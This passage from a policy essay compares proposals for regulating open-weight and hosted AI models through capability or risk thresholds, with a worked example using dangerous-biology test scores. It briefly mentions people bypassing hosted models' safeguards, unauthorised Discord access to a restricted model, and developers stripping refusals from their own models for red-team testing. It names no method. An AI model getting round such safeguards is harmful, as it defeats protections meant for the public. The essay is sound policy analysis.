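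Advocates of hands-off neutrality would consider it neutral for the Action Plan to say that developers choose how to release their models, but a mistake for it to encourage open models. They would object to the EU's exemption because it rewards one form of release, and to SB 1047 because it made developers responsible for other people's conduct. The voluntary review in the June order is closer to what they want, as long as it stays voluntary. Conner's description of it as de facto licensing suggests that companies may not feel free to refuse.

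Supporters of open release judge a rule by its effect on publication. They think equal duties to monitor or recall a model put open models at a disadvantage, and that the EU's exemption helps correct the imbalance. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) argues in its headline that the company wants "to ban everything that makes them good". This is unfair to the proposal for tests, which an open model could pass. The criticism applies better to any condition that requires the developer to keep control of the model, because open release differs from closed release in giving up that control.

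Supporters of restriction consider a rule neutral if it holds open and closed models to the same limit on harm. They would accept the EU's decision to withhold its open-source exemption from models with systemic risk, and they have good reason to reject a review that leaves out open models. Their standard is convincing when a rule is based on the harm that publishing a model would add, but much less convincing when the rule requires a safeguard that only a hosted service can have, such as user accounts.

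## Rules triggered by capability or measured risk

A government can put off a general choice between open and closed release by setting a condition in advance and acting only when a model meets it. Anthropic, for example, has asked for the same safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. Other proposals differ in who measures the models, what condition they set, and what happens to open and closed developers when a model meets it. Most of these still favour one form of release at that point.

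### Waiting with a trigger

The fullest official plan of this kind is in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which President Biden ordered in October 2023. The agency chose monitoring over restricting or promoting open weights. Officials would list specific risks, including unlikely ones, and for each risk choose indicators to track, a threshold for each indicator, and possible responses.

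Audits of closed models would give early warning of capabilities that open models usually reach later. NTIA calls the time between the two the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best during this period, since it may be impossible to remove a capability once an open model has it.

NTIA illustrates the method with the risk that AI will let more people build a weapon. Two indicators are how much training a person needs to succeed with the model's help and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a master's degree could do it using an unregulated specialist supplier, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and the supplier was already lightly regulated, the government would do nothing. If an average adult could do it even with heavily regulated materials, the government could only restrict the models.

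In this example, restricting the models means limiting both open weights and access to closed models. A milder option is to control which biological or chemical data customers may use to fine-tune a model through an API. This works only for closed models, since nobody can apply such a control to downloaded weights, so a closed developer might stay in business under it.

The plan leaves release decisions to developers until a model crosses a threshold. It leans slightly towards openness, because NTIA also suggests subsidies for open models and would intervene only once the added risks "substantially outweigh" the added benefits. If officials expected 10 units of benefit and 12 of harm from publishing a model, they would probably allow it. NTIA argues that restrictions would burden open developers heavily and that a ban would cut off evidence. The second argument is weaker, since hosted access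 can supply much of the same evidence.

Open models probably take much less time to catch up with closed ones than they did in 2024. The Center for AI Policy told NTIA that year that open models were about a year and a half behind, while the UK's AI Security Institute now puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months. If it took two months to test a closed model, three to agree on a response and two to put it into force, those seven months would fit easily within the old lag but use up all of the new one. Officials therefore need to agree on the response before any model crosses the threshold.

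### What became of the monitoring

NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. It relied partly on the US AI Safety Institute, which planned to test leading models before and after release. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's order, including its reporting requirements for advanced AI developers.

Some of the monitoring continues. CAISI, the institute's successor, measures how far Chinese open models trail American ones, which is the kind of evidence NTIA wanted. But it tested Z.ai's models after their release, and the results do not automatically trigger any restrictions.

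The voluntary review that followed Trump's June 2026 order could have supplied the early warning, but it reportedly excludes open weights. The administration didn't plan to publish its framework, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. An article in Tech Policy Press interprets the exclusion as covering Chinese models as well as those of Meta and the start-up Reflection, and attributes it partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association.

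An early-warning system that relies on closed models can still work if it leaves out open ones, but somebody would have to use the results to limit later open releases. A voluntary framework that excludes those releases can't do that. The United States has therefore kept some of NTIA's measuring but not the trigger for limiting releases.

### Release in tiers

In the tiered system that Özcan and colleagues propose, AI safety institutes would set the thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. The institutes could follow the model of the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly reviews advances in chemistry that could affect the Chemical Weapons Convention. Alternatively, the institutes could work with national security agencies and use classified evidence in their tests without publishing it.

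Once a model crossed a threshold, only vetted researchers could download it, and its developer would have to check their credentials and pay to run the system. The tiers would change much less for a closed developer, whose model already runs on its own servers. Closed release would therefore become the default above the threshold.

Özcan and colleagues suggest that better ways to trace or watermark models might eventually allow more open access, though people can get around the current techniques. They also warn that the institutes have different priorities. In mid-2025 the UK institute focused on frontier risks, while Singapore's seemed to focus more on particular applications. If one country's institute approves a model that another's would restrict, people in both countries can download it.

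### Letting defenders go first

In Commey's comparison of release policies, a plan that lets selected defenders use a model before its developer publishes the weights did best at the baseline values. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes open models, describes how this could work. Defenders would first use the model through an API to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internals. The public would get monitored access before the company decided whether to publish the weights.

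At the fine-tuning stage, customers of the company's Tinker service can train a model with their own data and methods, while the company keeps the weights and can monitor for misuse or end access. This is riskier than ordinary hosted access, where people can only send requests, but less risky than publishing the weights.

The developer does the measuring. Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models itself and had four outside organisations test Inkling before release. It also trained versions to comply with harmful requests, because it doesn't count refusals as a lasting safeguard. These versions gave no help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models give. For more capable models, the company concedes it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or how to measure whether society is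 ready.

A government that turned this into law would have to decide when the defenders' window ends. If it ends after a fixed number of weeks, the rule only delays publication. The rule can also be neutral between open and closed release if general hosted access has to wait for the same period, as it did when Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected defenders. If the window lasts until defences are ready, and nobody knows how to measure readiness, the delay could become a ban.

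A head start for defenders also protects people only if outsiders can't get access early. Interconnects AI points out that people on Discord got unauthorised access to Mythos during its most limited private test, and that people keep bypassing the safeguards of hosted models. This is a fair criticism of treating hosted access as safe by definition. Such leaks may make the defenders' head start shorter than the official one, but they do less lasting damage than publishing the weights, because a company can close the accounts it finds.

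### Separate rules for each part of an AI system

In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that a single policy on openness makes little sense because an AI system has many parts, each of which can be more or less open. They list seven: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), operational controls and records, and the people who build and train the system. They criticise NTIA for concentrating on weights, and the EU for giving open models lighter duties without requiring transparency about their datasets.

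One example is a self-driving car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair at night. Investigators would need the training data to check whether it included enough people like her and enough scenes in poor light. They would need the logs to tell whether the car failed to detect her or braked too late. But training data may contain medical records or intimate photographs, and attackers can use logs to find a system's weaknesses. A government could therefore give investigators access to the logs, require a public description of the data, and let the developer decide whether to release the weights.

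This proposal would affect closed developers more than the others would, because it might require them to open some parts of their systems even if they keep the weights private. Developers that publish only their weights might also have to disclose more. Nobel and colleagues don't set a single threshold or name a single body to measure it. Instead, policymakers would weigh each part of a system against safety, innovation, democratic control and national security, then use tools such as liability law, competition law and public funding to get the mix they want.

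Assessing seven parts against four goals takes 28 judgements, before considering how the parts affect each other. Nobel and colleagues also say that the most acute safety risk comes from publishing weights, so their approach doesn't avoid the main dispute. It is useful in practice because it shows that some benefits of openness, especially accountability, don't depend on publishing the weights. A government can pursue those benefits while undecided about the rest.

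### A safe harbour in exchange for open models

Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security. Just Security explains that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at competitors because antitrust law is too unclear. The obstacle may be even greater for start-ups, which have less time for legal reviews.

The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection, called a safe harbour, in exchange for regular open releases. A company that accepted it would have to publish a model if it passed an independent evaluation, whereas the other proposals require companies to withhold models that fail one. A company could stay fully closed by giving up the protection, while one that already publishes its models would mainly have to accept the tests and the release schedule.

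This isn't neutral, and the institute calls it a market intervention, though a "minimally impairing" one. It expects the public to gain from lower prices, because any company with servers can offer a published model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

Congress would have to decide whether a company keeps its protection if its models keep failing the evaluations. A company that kept it could cooperate with competitors without publishing anything, so it would have a reason to welcome failure. Losing the protection would give the company a reason to press the evaluators to pass its models. The law would also have to define "capable", or companies could meet the schedule with old models that few people want.

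*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. If security work doesn't require the exemption, the public gets only the open models in return for weaker competition law. The government could buy those models more directly, for example through Hedlin's advance market commitment.

### Two models that reach the same threshold

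Suppose regulators test models on 100 tasks in dangerous biology, with all safeguards removed. The rule covers any model that completes at least 40. Its developer must then show that a determined user could get working help on no more than 5. Two companies each have a model that completes 60 tasks. One plans to host its model, and the other plans to publish the weights.

The first company adds filters that stop 95% of the successful attempts, which leaves 60 × 0.05 = 3 tasks, so it may go ahead. Users can remove the second company's filters and refusals, so it has to weaken the model's underlying ability. If it leaves hazardous material out of the training data and the score falls to 15, it still can't publish, because it would have to remove more than 90% of the ability to pass.

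The rule could also stop the hosted model. If testers got past its filters a fifth of the time, they would get help on 60 × 0.2 = 12 tasks. For the test to be fair, testers therefore have to attack the hosted model's safeguards as seriously as they attack the published weights.

Other duties would produce different results from the same test score.

| Duty above the threshold | Hosted model | Model to be published |
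| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the test results | Can comply and release | Can comply and release |
| Monitor users and close accounts | Can comply | Can't comply for downloaded copies |
| Allow help on no more than 5 tasks | Can comply with strong filters | Must remove the ability itself |
| Add no more than 5 tasks to what existing open models can do | Passes if an open model already completes 55 | Passes if an open model already completes 55 |

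The third duty holds both companies to the same risk limit, but it may in effect ban publication. If the law sets one limit and accepts different safeguards, Anthropic's request for equal tests is compatible with Hedlin's expectation that open models will need different safety rules.

Whether the rule amounts to a ban depends on the danger. For biology, Thinking Machines cites early experiments in which filtering the training data reduced harmful abilities without affecting unrelated ones, though a very capable model might still infer the missing facts. Filtering is much harder for hacking, so a strict limit there would probably ban the publication of leading models for now, and lawmakers who set one should say so.

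The fourth duty is easier on open developers because it counts only added risk, but the limit can rise with each release. If an open model completes 55 tasks, the next can complete 60 and still pass, and the one after that 65. Together, these small increases add a lot of risk. Comparing each new model with a fixed starting point would prevent this, but it would also hold back models that add little to what people can already download. A cautious company would then lose users to a less cautious one without making anyone much safer.

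### Where thresholds can fail

Setting the threshold at 40 tasks and the limit at 5 depends on the same uncertain judgements about benefits and harms as a general choice between open and closed release. Even with better tests, someone has to estimate how harmful a dangerous release would be. Suppose 5 of 100 models are too dangerous to publish, and a test catches 4 of them but also wrongly flags 10 of the other 95. If each dangerous release would do 100 units of harm to society and each mistaken delay does 5, the test prevents 400 units of harm and causes 50. If each dangerous release would do only 10 units of harm, the test prevents 40 and still causes 50, so it does more harm than good.

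A threshold narrows the disagreement, because officials don't have to find the best degree of openness for every model. They can also set the threshold before they know which company's model will cross it, which makes favouritism a little harder.

Tests can also miss what people later get a model to do. Thinking Machines removed the refusals from its own models, but an attacker might also add specialised data or connect a model to better tools. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and note that standard tests often miss such changes. The company that hosts a model can test it again as techniques improve and tighten its safeguards. For a published model, regulators need to allow for future discoveries before release. If they think later work could add 10 tasks to its score, they might apply the rule to published models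 that complete 30 tasks instead of 40. The thresholds for hosted and published models would then differ, even though the aim was to hold both to the same level of risk.

A rule triggered by evidence of actual harm can work for a hosted model, but with published weights it would take effect after people already had copies. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model had been released. A rule on publishing weights therefore has to be triggered by tests of a model's capabilities, even though such tests are a poorer guide to harm than real incidents.
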